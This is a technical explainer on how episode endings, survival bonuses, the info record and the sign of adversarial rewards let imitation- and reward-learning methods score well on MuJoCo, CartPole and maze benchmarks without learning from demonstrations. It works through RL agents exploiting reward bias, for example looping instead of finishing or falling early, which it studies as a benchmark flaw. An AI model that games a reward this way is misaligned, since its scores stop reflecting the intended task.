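# How episode endings and survival bonuses let imitation and reward-learning benchmarks be passed without learning the task

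## What these benchmarks are meant to test, and what an episode's end reveals

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. In reward learning, the program first infers a numerical measure of success from demonstrations or people's judgements, then practises until it does well by that measure. Both are used for tasks whose goal people can show or recognise but struggle to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. There is no obvious formula for calculating from a robot's sensor readings how well it scrambled the egg.

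Researchers usually test such methods on tasks that do have a formula, which they hide from the learner during training and use afterwards to score the result. The most popular tasks involve simulated robots that have to run without falling over, and for most of these robots the simulator ends the run when the robot falls. A learner that receives the same positive reward at every step, whatever it does, will still learn to stay upright if falling ends the reward, and staying upright can earn a good share of the hidden score. This is an example of *leakage*, which here means that information about the task reaches the learner through the environment's design and not through demonstrations or feedback.

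### Rewards, returns and the two ways an episode can end

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each time step the environment is in some *state*, such as the positions and speeds of a robot's joints, and the learner (or *agent*) picks an *action*, such as the torques at the motors. The environment moves to a new state and hands back a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to a stop, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. During training, algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

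G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The states, actions, dynamics and rewards together form a Markov decision process. *Learning from Observation* (2025), a survey of the field, defines imitation learning as the same setup with expert demonstrations in place of the reward.

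An episode can end through *termination*, when the agent reaches a final state such as the robot falling or the car arriving at the flag, or through *truncation*, when only a time limit stops it. The Farama Foundation maintains Gymnasium, a standard software interface for these environments, and its *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* explains why the distinction matters for training. A terminal state has a value of zero because no reward can follow it. A truncated state keeps the value it would have had if the run had continued, because the time limit is imposed from outside the task and does not appear in the agent's observations.

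So termination, unlike a properly handled truncation, means that the reward is zero from then on. Even without a demonstration, the policy learns to delay termination if ordinary steps bring positive rewards, because ending the episode forfeits them, and to hurry towards it if they bring negative rewards, because ending the episode avoids them.

An environment with terminations has *variable-length episodes*, because the agent's behaviour affects how long they last. If only a time limit can end an episode, the environment has *fixed-length episodes*, and the agent cannot control how many rewards it collects.

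### Four ways to learn without the reward

Behavioural cloning, the simplest method, treats the demonstrations as a labelled dataset, with each recorded state as an input and the expert's action as the correct answer. It fits a policy π by maximising the sum of log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs. Its known weakness is that errors compound, because small mistakes carry the agent into states the demonstrations never covered, where it performs poorly and drifts further (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*).

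Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the expert's demonstrated behaviour, then runs ordinary reinforcement learning on that function. The recovered reward may still be useful when the robot or its surroundings change. However, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, and one of them is a constant. With fixed-length episodes, a constant reward makes every policy equally good, so it fits any behaviour without giving any information about the task. With variable-length episodes, it ranks policies by how long their episodes last.

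Adversarial imitation learning trains two networks against each other. One is the policy. The other, the *discriminator*, is a classifier that receives state-action pairs from both the expert and the policy and estimates where each came from; its output D(s, a) is the probability that the pair came from the expert. (Some papers use the opposite convention, which makes their formulas look upside down.) The policy then trains by reinforcement learning on a reward computed from D. In the best-known version, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning or GAIL, that reward is

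r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)).

Behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's earns a high reward, and behaviour it confidently classifies as the policy's earns close to zero. Training alternates between the two networks until, ideally, the discriminator does no better than chance. At that point D = 0.5 and the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The reward is never negative.

Learning from preference comparisons uses a person's choices instead of demonstrations. In Christiano and colleagues' version, a person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and indicates the better one. A network predicts a reward for every step, and the method models the probability that the person prefers clip 1 as exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)), where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices,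 while the policy learns from the predicted reward. With 700 comparisons per task, the method performed nearly as well as reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated control tasks.

### The usual test

Most of the test tasks run in MuJoCo, a physics engine. Hopper is a single hopping leg, Walker2d is a pair of legs, Ant is a four-legged body, Humanoid is a rough human figure, and HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner. The standard reward is mainly for moving forward. For several of the robots, it also includes a *survival bonus*, a constant positive reward for each step the agent stays in the permitted states. HalfCheetah is the only one of these robots that can't end its episode by anything it does.

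The researchers train an expert by reinforcement learning on the true reward and record some of its episodes. They then train the imitator in the same simulator without that reward, run the finished policy for several episodes, and average the true returns. For preference learning, they can also simulate the human judge by always choosing the clip with the higher true reward.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) followed this recipe in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, in a comparison that used four expert episodes, ten random seeds and ten scoring episodes per seed. Following the original GAIL experiments, they kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. They did this to make the task harder, because behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when given complete recordings.

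Recent papers still use this recipe. *Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2026) tests its method on the Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant robots, with a single expert episode to learn from. *SD2AIL* (2025) uses the same four robots and compares raw returns. With one demonstration, its method reached a maximum of 3,441 on Hopper, against 3,402 for the expert. Other benchmarks score the movement itself. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) measures errors in joint positions and in the positions and rotations of body parts, so a robot that stood still should score badly when the recording shows it walking.

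Raw returns differ wildly between robots, so many papers report a *normalised score*:

score = (R − R_random) / (R_expert − R_random)

Here R is the average return of the tested policy. A random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, although some papers multiply the scores by 100. The top of the scale also varies between benchmarks. *When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) lists the constants for a set of humanoid tasks in which a success threshold replaces the expert's return. For walking, the random policy's return is 2.377 and the threshold is 700.

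The bottom of the normalised scale deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. A score of 0 is set by a random policy, which soon makes a two-legged robot fall. A policy that has learned to balance from a constant reward may score well above 0, even though it has learned nothing from the expert's demonstrations. The scale doesn't show what such a policy would score.

### One bit solves CartPole

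CartPole is the clearest example of how an episode's end can reveal information about the reward. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. Under the current rules, given on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the true reward is +1 at every step. The episode terminates when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart strays too far from the centre. A time limit truncates the episode at 500 steps, so the best possible return is 500.

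If the true reward is hidden and the learner instead receives a constant c at every step, an episode of T steps returns cT. If c is positive, the best policy is the one whose episodes last longest, which is also the best policy under the true reward, because the true return is T. If c is negative, the best policy drops the pole as fast as it can. If c is zero, every policy has the same return, so there is nothing to learn. The best policy is the same whether c is 0.001 or 1,000, so the learner only has to get one bit right, the sign of c.

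MountainCar is the opposite case. A car in a valley has to build up momentum to reach a flag on the hill. According to the Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* page, the true reward is −1 per step, reaching the flag terminates the episode, and a time limit truncates it at 200 steps. Any negative constant matches the true reward up to scale, so the demonstrations need to supply only the minus sign. A positive constant rewards the car for staying away from the flag. With a negative constant, finding a sequence of pushes that reaches the flag can still take a lot of trial and error, but a learner with the true reward faces the same search.

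Often the demonstrations or preferences do not determine even the sign of the reward. GAIL's reward is positive whatever the demonstrations contain, which is the right sign for CartPole but the wrong one for MountainCar. No number of preference comparisons between clips of equal length can determine the sign, because adding the same constant to every step's predicted reward raises both clips' totals equally and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave this constant undetermined, and they shift the predicted rewards to an average of zero. The shift is harmless when episodes have a fixed length, but in CartPole, where an episode ends if the pole falls, it could determine whether the agent learns to keep the pole up.

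Claiming that an algorithm learned from demonstrations implies that the demonstrations produced its score and that replacing them with noise would lower it. A perfect 500 on CartPole is no evidence for that. Kostrikov and colleagues make the same complaint about GAIL. They argue that the reinforcement learning step can often solve the task as long as the reward is positive, so it is hard to credit the result to the reward that GAIL learned. Comparisons between algorithms are also less reliable. The documentation of imitation, an open-source library of these methods, makes the single-bit argument and warns that an algorithm whose built-in reward sign happens to suit the benchmark may beat an unbiased one. Two implementations of the same algorithm may score differently for the same reason.

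A score that depends on how episodes end is weak evidence of how the method will do without that information. The people who wrote the termination rules knew the goal, and real tasks do not usually come with such an informative ending. Termination is still useful in practice. It speeds up training, because the simulator spends no time on a robot that has already fallen, and an engineer with a real robot would happily use a fall detector. The imitation documentation makes an exception for tasks where the ending is trivial but the task is not, such as a robot that must solve a Rubik's cube and whose episode ends if it falls over. Staying upright helps a little there, but most of the problem remains. The running robots lie somewhere between CartPole and the cube, because their hidden reward also increases with speed, and a robot cannot learn which way to run from a rule about falling.

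Behavioural cloning cannot exploit episode endings or survival bonuses. Its loss compares the predicted action with the expert's on each recorded transition separately. No reward or return enters the calculation, so episode length cannot affect it. DAgger, a variant in which the expert supplies the correct action for states that the learner's own policy visits, cannot exploit them either. Both methods still score lower when the robot falls, so the standard comparison favours adversarial methods, which get a hint from the simulator's episode endings in addition to the demonstrations. Some of the gap may reflect a real advantage, since practice in the simulator helps against compounding errors, but the score alone cannot separate that advantage from the effect of the hint.

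In 2017, Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments because termination conditions encode information about the task even when the reward is hidden. A year later, Kostrikov and colleagues measured the effect on Hopper. A policy trained on rewards from an untrained discriminator, which gave the same output for every state and action, reached about a third of the expert's return.

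## Finding the leaks in an environment's rules

In Hopper, Kostrikov and colleagues measured a return of a third of the expert's. Anyone could have guessed roughly that figure from the environment's documentation, without training a policy. An audit starts with what ends an episode and how much of the hidden score a robot earns by surviving. It then looks for other signs of success that reach the training code.

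### The rules for five robots

The table below lists the default rules for version 5 of the running robots, the version the Farama Foundation recommends. The figures come from its *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant*, *Humanoid* and *Half Cheetah* pages. Height is the torso's height in metres. Lean is the torso's angle in radians, where 0.2 is about 11 degrees and 1 is about 57. Speed is in metres per second. The control cost is a weight multiplied by the sum of the squared motor commands, and the maximum in brackets is the cost with every motor at its limit.

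| Robot | The episode continues while | Survival bonus per step | Forward reward per step | Costs per step | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | height is above 0.7, lean is between −0.2 and 0.2, and other state values are between −100 and 100 | 1 | 1 × speed | control: weight 0.001 (at most 0.003) | 1,000 steps |
| Walker2d | height is between 0.8 and 2.0 and lean is between −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 × speed | control: weight 0.001 (at most 0.006) | 1,000 steps |
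| Ant | height is between 0.2 and 1.0 | 1 | 1 × speed | control: weight 0.5 (at most 4); contact forces: weight 0.0005 | 1,000 steps |
| Humanoid | height is between 1.0 and 2.0 | 5 | 1.25 × speed | control: weight 0.1 (at most 0.272); contact forces: weight 0.0000005 | 1,000 steps |
| HalfCheetah | always | none | 1 × speed | control: weight 0.1 (at most 0.6) | 1,000 steps |

Walker2d and Ant episodes also end if the simulation produces a value that is not finite.

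Some of these rules leak more about the task than others. Hopper's episode continues only while its torso is within about 11 degrees of upright, so a policy that learns to survive also learns a fairly exact posture. Walker2d can lean five times as far. The rules for Ant and Humanoid check only height, so an Ant on its back would keep collecting the bonus as long as its torso stayed more than 20 centimetres above the ground.

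Ant is also the only robot whose control cost can cancel its bonus. Random motor commands, uniform between −1 and 1, give it an average control cost of about 1.33 per step, while the bonus is only 1. A constant reward doesn't penalize large motor commands, so an Ant that has learned only to survive could still score below zero. Looking only at the bonus would therefore overestimate the score Ant can get just by surviving.

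Users can load other robots into these environments, but they must choose the limits themselves. The Farama Foundation's version 5 announcement, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, includes example settings for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. These limit its torso height to between 0.48 and 0.68 metres, a range of 20 centimetres, compared with 80 for the Ant. A policy that stays within such a narrow range has learned a good deal about how the robot should stand, all of it from whoever chose the two limits.

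Documentation can be wrong, so it helps to also print the settings from the running environment. The Humanoid page, for instance, gives the simulator's time step as 0.001 seconds but uses 0.003 in the calculation that follows. That error is harmless, but a similar one in a height limit would not be.

### Which constant reward each kind of ending favours

Episodes in Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid end early only when something has gone wrong, so a positive constant reward helps in all of them, as it does in CartPole.

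In tasks that end early only on success, such as MountainCar or a maze that ends at the goal, a constant negative reward helps the agent learn. In *Reward Leakage in Imitation Learning* (2022), the blogger amy12xx tested this on small grid worlds and simple 3D mazes, using a variant of GAIL that learns from images without seeing the expert's actions. When amy12xx deleted the part of the discriminator's loss that uses expert data, the network gave every input a negative reward. The agent quickly learned the mazes with that reward, but the version that used the demonstrations failed.

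The experiment used only three random seeds. When amy12xx tried several fixed constants in place of the network's output, none worked, though in theory they should have. The difficulty of learning from images, poor tuning or the choice of discount factor may explain the failure, according to amy12xx. The network's output also shifted during training, so it was not quite a constant reward. Still, it used no expert data, so whatever the agent learned about reaching the goal must have come from the environment.

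In some tasks, both success and failure end the episode. One of amy12xx's grids has a goal on the far side of a strip of lava, and stepping into either ends the episode. A negative constant reward favours ending the episode as soon as possible, usually by stepping into the lava because it is closer. If the constant is positive, the agent learns to avoid both the lava and the goal. Neither sign produces the intended behaviour, and the reward that had solved the mazes failed here. Such a task is a better test of imitation than a plain maze, at least against this leak, although a separate success flag could still reveal the goal.

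HalfCheetah never terminates, so neither a positive nor a negative reward helps by changing the episode's length. This makes it a useful comparison for the other robots. If a method does well on Hopper and Walker2d but badly on HalfCheetah, leakage is one of the first explanations to check, although other differences between the robots could also explain the gap.

Sorting tasks this way also helps interpret mixed results. With a positive reward, amy12xx found little sign of leakage on a second group of tasks: CartPole, Acrobot, Pendulum, Hopper and a walker. The rules predict this for Acrobot and Pendulum. Acrobot ends when a swinging arm reaches its target height, so a positive reward has the wrong sign, and Pendulum ends only at its time limit, so no constant reward can help. The results for CartPole and Hopper are harder to explain. amy12xx argues that an agent can't exploit the ending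 because reaching the goal and reaching the time limit both take a full-length episode. But this argument omits falls, which end the episode early and which the agent learns to avoid. Kostrikov and colleagues' Hopper result does suggest leakage, though their experiment did not involve learning from images, which may account for some of the difference.

### How much of an expert's return is survival bonus

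Knowing the right sign does not show how many points it is worth. For that, split the return into its parts:

return = (bonus × steps survived) + forward reward − costs

*SD2AIL* gives its Hopper expert a return of 3,402. If the expert stays up for all 1,000 steps, the survival bonus accounts for 1,000 of those points, or 29 per cent. The control cost can't exceed 3 points over the episode, so forward motion accounts for practically all of the other 2,402. The forward reward is the hopper's speed, so this expert averages about 2.4 metres per second. An expert that fell early would get less of its return from the bonus and would have to move faster to reach the same total.

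The Hopper page also gives a reward threshold of 3,800, which is a target score for the task, not the return of a particular expert. A policy that reached it in a full episode would get 26 per cent of its return from the survival bonus, so the bonus's share doesn't change much between a good Hopper expert and a very good one.

A Hopper that balanced on the spot for the whole episode would therefore score about 1,000, a little under a third of the *SD2AIL* expert's return. According to amy12xx, Kostrikov and colleagues' policy also scored about 1,000, with a reward of 0.5 at every step. This suggests that the policy had learned to stand and little else, but a robot that hopped forward at one metre per second and fell after 500 steps would earn the same total. Episode length and distance travelled would show which it did.

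Leakage can produce scores above 1,000. A robot that drifts forward while keeping its balance scores more, and one that drifts backwards scores less, but the constant reward is the same for both.

Humanoid's bonus is five times as large, which makes the problem worse. A robot that survives the full 1,000 steps earns 5,000 points even if it never moves forward. The forward reward is 1.25 times the robot's speed, so it matches the bonus only if the robot averages 4 metres per second, a decent running pace for a person. At 1 metre per second, the bonus would supply 80 per cent of the points before penalties.

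The Farama Foundation gives no reward threshold for Humanoid, so the calculation has to start from the expert return in whichever paper is under review. For an expert that survives every episode, the bonus share is 5,000 divided by that return. If the return were 6,000, the share would be 83 per cent. If it were 10,000, the share would be half. With the weaker of these two experts, an imitator could reach five-sixths of the expert's return by standing still, apart from the small cost of using its motors. (Its normalised score would be slightly lower, because normalising subtracts the random policy's return from both figures.)

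Standing up is not trivial for a simulated human figure that must choose 17 motor commands at every step, and a policy trained on a constant reward may never learn to do it. The split shows how many points are available for survival, but finding out how many a learner collects takes a training run.

### Why scores from different versions are not comparable

The number at the end of an environment's name, such as Hopper-v5, is its version. The Farama Foundation dates version 0 to 2016. Version 1 raised the time limit to 1,000 steps, and version 3 turned many of the rules into settings, including `terminate_when_unhealthy`, which can turn termination off. Hopper versions 2 and earlier accept no such settings, so turning termination off requires changing the environment's code or wrapping it in more code.

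Version 5 came out with Gymnasium 1.0.0 in October 2024, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*. The developers still maintain version 4 so people can reproduce older results. In June 2025 they moved versions 2 and 3 to a separate package.

Before version 5, the environment gave the survival bonus on every step, including the step on which the robot fell. Version 5 gives it only while the robot is within its limits. With termination switched on, the fall is the last step of the episode, so the change removes one bonus per fall, which is worth 1 point on Hopper and 5 on Humanoid. This hardly matters to a policy that lasts for hundreds of steps, but early in training, when an episode may last only 20 steps, it is 5 per cent of the total bonus. The Farama Foundation reports that the new rule makes learning faster. An imitation learner never receives this reward, so in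 imitation research the change affects only the expert's training and the final scores.

A leak matters more when termination is switched off, because a fallen robot then stays in the simulation. If the environment kept giving it the survival bonus, a robot lying on the floor could collect the full 1,000 points on Hopper. The change log for version 5 doesn't list this case separately. A useful check for anyone who uses the switch in version 3 or 4 is to knock a robot over and look at the rewards that follow.

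Other changes affect one robot at a time:

- **Walker2d:** versions 2 to 4 gave the left foot about twice as much friction as the right. Version 5 gives both feet the higher value, so the right foot slides less and takes more force to move.
- **Ant:** version 4 leaves contact forces out of the observation and the reward by default, and version 5 includes them in both. The observation grows from 27 numbers to 105, so a policy trained on the default version 4 robot can't even run on version 5. The effect on the score is small. With the default limits on contact forces, the new cost can't exceed about 39 points over a full episode.
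- **Humanoid:** a bug in version 4 sets the contact cost to zero at every step. Version 5 corrects it.

Environments with the same version number can still differ. The developers altered the Humanoid model in release 0.21.0 of Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, without changing the environment's version number. The Farama Foundation warns that training results from before and after that release are not comparable. In the GitHub bug report *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, users found that contact forces in Ant and Humanoid were always zero under MuJoCo 2.0, so the same environment gave different rewards depending on which version of MuJoCo was installed.

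A fair comparison therefore requires running every method, including the expert, in the same installation. Copying an expert's return from an older paper to save computing time can shift every normalised score in a table. As well as naming the environment, such as Walker2d, the write-up should give its version, the versions of the library and the simulator, and any settings that differ from the defaults.

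### Success flags and rewards in the info record

Like episode endings, the `info` record can leak information. A Gymnasium environment returns this record at each step, with extra details about what has just happened. Researchers who carefully hide the reward can easily forget about `info`.

In version 5, `info` contains the separate terms of the true reward, under names such as `reward_forward` and `reward_survive`. Adding up each term over an episode gives the split between survival and motion, which is useful for scoring. But the environment returns `info` along with the observation, so it also returns the reward that is meant to be hidden.

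Even without those entries, an algorithm can still compute the forward reward from `info`. Hopper's observation leaves out how far the robot has travelled, but `info` includes it as `x_position`. The forward reward is the change in `x_position` from one step to the next, divided by the 0.008 seconds between actions.

Other entries show how an episode ended. amy12xx points to `TimeLimit.truncated`, a flag in the older Gym library that shows whether an episode ran out of time. In a maze where episodes otherwise end only at the goal, an episode that ended without running out of time must have succeeded. Some simulated robot-arm tasks report success directly with an `is_success` flag. In the arm environments described in the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API*, training code can also call `compute_reward`, which returns the true reward for any pair of achieved and desired goals.

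None of this leaks anything unless some part of the training code reads it. GAIL's discriminator normally takes only states and actions. The reinforcement learning library underneath it is another matter, and amy12xx gives an example from Stable Baselines3, a widely used one. When an episode runs out of time, the library adds an extra amount to the last reward:

adjusted reward = r + γV(s)

Here V(s) is the learner's current estimate of the return it would have collected from the final state s onwards. The library adds nothing to the last reward after a fall. If the reward is always 1 and γ is 0.99, V(s) approaches 100 for a robot that never falls. The last reward then rises to about 100 if the episode runs out of time, but stays at 1 if the episode ends in a fall.

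This adjustment is the correct way to handle truncation, as the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* explains. But it applies to whatever reward the learner receives, even a meaningless one, and it makes training treat falling differently from surviving.

The Farama Foundation notes that training code which runs many copies of an environment in parallel often skips the extra calculation and assumes that every ending is a termination. As a result, the same environment can help two versions of GAIL by different amounts, even if they use the same discriminator. On HalfCheetah, skipping the calculation distorts the learner's estimates but gives it nothing to exploit, because every policy reaches the time limit at the same step.

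The remedy is to keep the full `info` record for scoring and pass the learner a copy stripped of everything except the time-limit flag, if the library needs one. To check whether the training code used anything else, one can train once with each copy from the same random seed, on a setup where repeated runs give identical results. If the two runs diverge, the training code was reading an entry it shouldn't have had.

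## Calculating what a constant reward teaches

Whether a robot learns to stay upright depends on the reward it receives during training. If that reward is constant, you can work out its effect by hand.

### The return from a constant reward

Suppose the learner receives the same reward c at every step of an episode that lasts T steps, and nothing afterwards. Its discounted return is

G = c + γc + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

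Discounting doesn't change the rule from CartPole: G rises with T if c is positive and falls with T if c is negative.

When GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, the reward is a constant c = ln 2, about 0.693. With γ = 0.99, a Hopper that falls at step 50 has a return of about 27.4, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps has a return of about 69.3. If c is −ln 2, the same episodes return −27.4 and −69.3, and the robot does best by falling on the first step, which returns −0.69.

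Because of discounting, a robot that falls at step 500 earns a return of 68.9, measured from the start of the episode, and another 500 steps would add less than half a point. The incentive to stay up persists throughout the episode, however, because the learner estimates future return from every state. At step 900, a robot that could stay up indefinitely would lose about 69.3 by falling, provided the training code doesn't treat the time limit as a termination.

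The effect comes entirely from the zero reward after an episode ends. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with a reward of 0. If the reward in that state were c forever instead, every policy would have a return of c/(1 − γ), or 69.3, and a fall would not reduce it. This is why Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the terminal, or absorbing, state.

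When every episode has the same length T, a constant reward gives every policy the same return, so an agent learns nothing from it. For the same reason, adding a constant to an informative reward doesn't change the ranking of policies.

If episodes vary in length, an added constant can reverse the ranking. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes how a network trained on preferences may end up estimating an action's *advantage*, which measures how far the action falls short of the best one available. Like a reward learned from preferences, this estimate includes an undetermined constant, so the best actions might be scored 0.1 in one training run and −0.1 in another. If a researcher then uses the estimate as a reward with γ = 0.99, an endless episode of best actions is worth 10 in the first run and −10 in the second, so a robot trained on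 the same data could learn either to stay up or to fall. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids the problem, because the constant doesn't affect which action scores highest.

### The signs of the three usual adversarial rewards

Rewards in adversarial imitation learning vary from step to step, but their sign affects episode length in the same way as the sign of a constant reward. The table evaluates the three usual reward formulas at three values of the discriminator output D, using natural logarithms. The last formula comes from Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL), a method closely related to GAIL.

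| Reward | D = 0.1 | D = 0.5 | D = 0.9 | Effect on episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D), used in GAIL | 0.11 | 0.69 | 2.30 | always positive, so it favours long episodes (survival bias) |
| log D | −2.30 | −0.69 | −0.11 | always negative, so it favours short episodes (termination bias) |
| log D − log(1 − D), used in AIRL | −2.20 | 0 | 2.20 | depends on D |

Either bias can outweigh the quality of the imitation. Suppose an expert solves a maze in 10 steps. Under GAIL's reward, a perfect imitator with D = 0.5 throughout gets a return of 6.6, while an agent that wanders for 200 steps with D = 0.1 gets 9.1. With log D as the reward, the problem appears on Hopper, where a perfect imitator that stays up for 1,000 steps gets a return of −69.3, while a robot with D = 0.1 that falls after 20 steps gets −41.9.

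The sign of GAIL's reward depends partly on a constant dropped from its derivation. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) derives the reward from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the policy's behaviour differs from the expert's. The result is −log(1 − D) − ln 2, and the paper drops the ln 2 because it is a constant. If the ln 2 were kept, an untrained discriminator that outputs 0.5 everywhere would give a reward of exactly zero. The derivation of AIRL's reward similarly drops a −1, and keeping it would make that reward more negative.

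Their derivation can legitimately drop a constant because it treats every episode as infinitely long. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) states more generally that these rewards minimise a divergence if all episodes have the same length. Hopper episodes vary in length, so they don't meet this condition.

Orsini and colleagues trained more than 500,000 agents to compare design choices. In five of their ten tasks, the episode ends early if a robot falls or a hand drops a pen. When they left the reward after termination at zero, the reward function −log(1 − D) did much better on these tasks than the alternatives. They take this as a sign that much of the learning came from the reward's bias rather than from imitating the expert.

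### Why a loop can beat the expert's route

A positive reward can also lead the agent away from a goal that the demonstrations show. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. From the start, the agent can only move to the middle. From there it can go back to the start or on to the goal, which ends the episode. The expert goes straight to the goal. A looping policy goes back to the start once before going to the goal.

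Given enough training, the discriminator's output for each move is P/(P + Q), where P is that move's share of the expert's data and Q is its share of the policy's. The expert's moves divide equally between start-to-middle and middle-to-goal. Half of the looping policy's moves are start-to-middle, a quarter are middle-to-goal and a quarter go back. GAIL's rewards are therefore:

- **Start to middle:** D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2, so the reward is 0.693.
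- **Middle to goal:** D = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the reward is 1.099.
- **Middle back to start:** D = 0, so the reward is 0.

With γ = 0.99, the two routes return:

direct: 0.693 + 0.99 × 1.099 = 1.78

looping: 0.693 + 0 + 0.99² × 0.693 + 0.99³ × 1.099 = 2.44

Kostrikov and colleagues give the two positive rewards as 0.3 and 0.477, which are base-10 logarithms. Using base 10 instead of natural logarithms multiplies every reward by 0.434. The returns become 0.77 and 1.06, and the loop still has the higher return.

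The direct route has the higher discounted return only if the start-to-middle reward is less than (1 − γ²)/γ times the middle-to-goal reward. At γ = 0.99 that limit is 0.022, and the actual reward is more than thirty times as large. With these rewards, γ would have to be below about 0.73 for the direct route to be better.

Retraining the discriminator corrects this very slowly. The more the policy loops, the smaller the share of its moves that reach the goal, so the discriminator's output for the goal-reaching move rises, and so does the reward. For a policy that loops n times per episode, the reward for reaching the goal is ln(n + 2), or 2.48 after ten loops. It would have to reach 34.5 before finishing was better than looping again, which would take about a thousand trillion loops.

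*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) extends the argument to an expert route of any length p. It assumes a discriminator that is never wrong, so the agent receives R for the expert's action in each state and 0 for any other. The constant-reward formula, with c = R and T = p, gives the expert's return. A looping policy copies the expert until the last step, then alternates forever between a wrong action and an expert one.

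The two policies have the same return up to the last step, so only the rewards from there on matter. The expert collects R and the episode ends. The looping policy collects 0, γR, 0, γ³R and so on, which adds up to γR/(1 − γ²). Looping pays if this is at least R:

γ ≥ 1 − γ², which means γ ≥ 0.618

The length of the route cancels out. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth 49.7R against R for finishing. The agent doesn't even have to loop for ever. A single detour before finishing brings γR + γ²R, which exceeds R above the same threshold. (The threshold in the three-state example is higher because the last move pays more than the others.)

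Lowering γ to 0.6 would remove the incentive but make most tasks unlearnable, because a reward ten steps away would count for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one. Orsini and colleagues found that values from 0.97 to 0.99 worked well on all their tasks.

### Rewards that can be positive or negative

Jena and colleagues propose using the AIRL reward, which they call neutral because it can take either sign. In their idealised setting, this reward gives −R for a wrong action instead of zero. From the last step onwards, the looping policy receives −R + γR − γ²R + …, which sums to −R/(1 + γ), or about −0.5R when γ is close to 1. The expert still receives R, so its return is higher for any discount factor. A wrong action that ends the episode early also receives −R, so there is no incentive to end it early either.

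The neutral reward fixes the three-state example. Going from start to middle earns 0, reaching the goal earns 0.69, and going back brings a heavy penalty. But the argument doesn't prove the general case, because it considers only loops that alternate one wrong action with one right one. Suppose the route nearly closes on itself, like a drive round a block, and one wrong move near the end takes the agent back by two expert steps. Each lap then earns −R + γR + γ²R, which is 0.97R at γ = 0.99. Repeating the loop forever is worth about 32.7R, while finishing is worth R.

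A trained discriminator would probably make these laps less attractive, since its output falls for moves that the policy repeats more often than the expert, but that is a separate argument. Unlike the neutral reward, *potential-based shaping*, a standard way of adding hints to a reward, rules out profitable loops. It gives every state a score Φ and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these additions cancel along the way. If terminal states score zero, the additions give every policy from the same starting state the same total, however often it loops.

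A more serious problem is the assumption of a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of R for every expert action. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained policy is easy to tell from an expert, so the AIRL reward is mostly negative early in training. If D = 0.1, each step gives a reward of −2.20. A robot that falls at step 20 gets a discounted return of −40, while one that stays up until step 200 gets −190. The robot therefore learns to fall sooner, and shorter episodes give it fewer chances to act like the expert.

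With an optimal discriminator, the average reward doesn't become positive later either. The AIRL reward is then ln(P/Q), with P and Q again the shares of the expert's and the policy's data. Suppose the expert uses two actions equally often and the policy uses them 90 and 10 per cent of the time. The policy's common action gets a reward of −0.59 and its rare one gets 1.61, so its average is −0.37. This average is the negative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, so it is never above zero and reaches zero only when the policy matches the expert exactly. A real discriminator trained to its optimum would therefore give a perfect imitator zero reward at every step, rather than the R that Jena and colleagues' ideal discriminator would give.

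In practice the discriminator lags behind the policy, which can collect positive rewards in the meantime, so experiments are needed to measure how much the negative average matters. Wang (2021), in *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning*, trained GAIL with eight reward formulas on six tasks, using five demonstrations and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The table gives normalised scores for four of the formulas. BipedalWalker is a two-legged robot from another simulator, and Reacher is an arm that moves its tip to a target.

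| Task | Can a fall end the episode? | −log(1 − D) | log D | log D − log(1 − D) | e^D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
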